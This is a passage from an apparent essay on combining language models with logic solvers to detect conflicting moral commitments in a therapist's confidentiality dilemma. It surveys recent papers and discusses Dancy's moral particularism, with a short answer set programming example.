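- *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with an SMT solver to find conflicting requirements. It raised no false alarms, found 83% of the conflicts and did better than ChatGPT alone.
- *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, in which language models alone struggled to find inconsistencies in tax codes. Translating the codes into Prolog made detection deterministic.
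- *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) found the opposite for privacy policies. Language models found real contradictions that the specialized tools missed entirely. Even so, at best only 26.3% of their reports were correct, and no confirmed contradiction turned up with every model and prompt.

The first two results favour formalization for texts that are already written as fairly precise rules. The therapist's remarks are less precise than a tax code and so harder to translate, and none of these studies measures how well either method would work on them.

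### Combining the two

A pipeline can use the language model to look for conflicts and the solver to confirm them. The model reads the therapist's whole text and proposes pairs of commitments that may conflict, with a witness for each pair. The therapist confirms that the witness is realistic, and the pipeline formalizes only the sentences involved. The therapist then has a handful of formulas to review instead of fifty, and the witness has already revealed the bridge premise. The solver cannot confirm a conflict the model failed to propose, so a short list of commitments is still worth formalizing in full.

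The opposite order also works. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a solver first finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints. The language model then decides whether it mistranslated one of them or the problem has no solution, in which case it should leave the formulas unchanged. Identifying the conflict makes "no solution" an acceptable answer, so the model is less likely to weaken a formula just to remove the contradiction. The same question is useful for moral commitments, but the therapist should answer it.

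A single check can also combine the two methods. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) introduces Logitext, a language in which some conditions remain in English inside a logical structure. The solver handles the structure and uses a language model for the English parts. For C2, "serious danger" could stay in English while "if … then" and "ought" became symbols. A proof would then depend on the language model classifying this threat as serious, but the therapist could see exactly which step relied on that classification.

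The procedure in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) suits a conversation that continues over weeks, although the paper applies it to a language model's own answers. The procedure formalizes each new answer, adds it to the earlier ones and runs the solver. When the set becomes unsatisfiable, the solver's core identifies the answers involved in the contradiction.

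### The particularist objection

Both methods start from written principles. *Moral particularists* doubt that morality depends on such principles. Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to develop this view, bases it on the *holism of reasons*, the idea that what counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even against the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives several examples. An act's illegality is normally a reason not to do it, but can be a reason to do it as a protest against an unjust law. Wiping someone's brow is normally considerate, but this gives no reason to wipe a torturer's.

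Dancy's view goes further than saying that rules have exceptions or that a weightier duty can outweigh a lighter one. Ross's prima facie duties always count in the same direction, even when they are outweighed. For Dancy, the fact that a patient spoke in confidence might sometimes be no reason for silence, for instance if he did so only to make the therapist an accomplice. One can add "unless he meant to make me an accomplice" to C1, but other cases will call for further conditions, and the list has no obvious end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a version of particularism, from Richard Holton, on which no finite set of principles can explain all the moral truths, whereas a solver can only take finite input.

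The main reply is that reasons can change direction in a regular way. Dancy's best-known kind of example involves a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red. Someone who has taken it should treat a red appearance as evidence of a blue object. Two answer set rules are enough to represent this:

```
red  :- looks_red, not drug.
blue :- looks_red, drug.
```

The same fact, `looks_red`, supports opposite conclusions depending on the context, yet the program is finite. So, as Pekka Väyrynen, Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge have argued, holism alone doesn't prove that morality can't be codified. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) also applies default logic to Dancy's argument. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principles that fit every case would be "cosmic accidents". That may be a good reason to doubt that a complete list of principles exists, but a consistency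 check needs only the commitments that the therapist currently accepts.

Particularists also accept a consistency requirement, which on Dancy's view is the ordinary one not to hold beliefs that can't all be true together. "All things considered, I ought to stay silent about what he said" and "all things considered, I ought to warn her" are verdicts about one case, and a solver can check them against B1 without any general principle.

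The objection does limit which premises a pipeline may add. If the therapist kept a similar secret last year, a generalist may demand either the same verdict now or a principle that distinguishes the two cases. A particularist requires only some reason for treating them differently. A checker that automatically turns last year's verdict into a rule for this patient therefore assumes generalism. For a particularist therapist, the checker should formalize the verdicts about this patient and treat C1 to C4 as reminders of what often matters.
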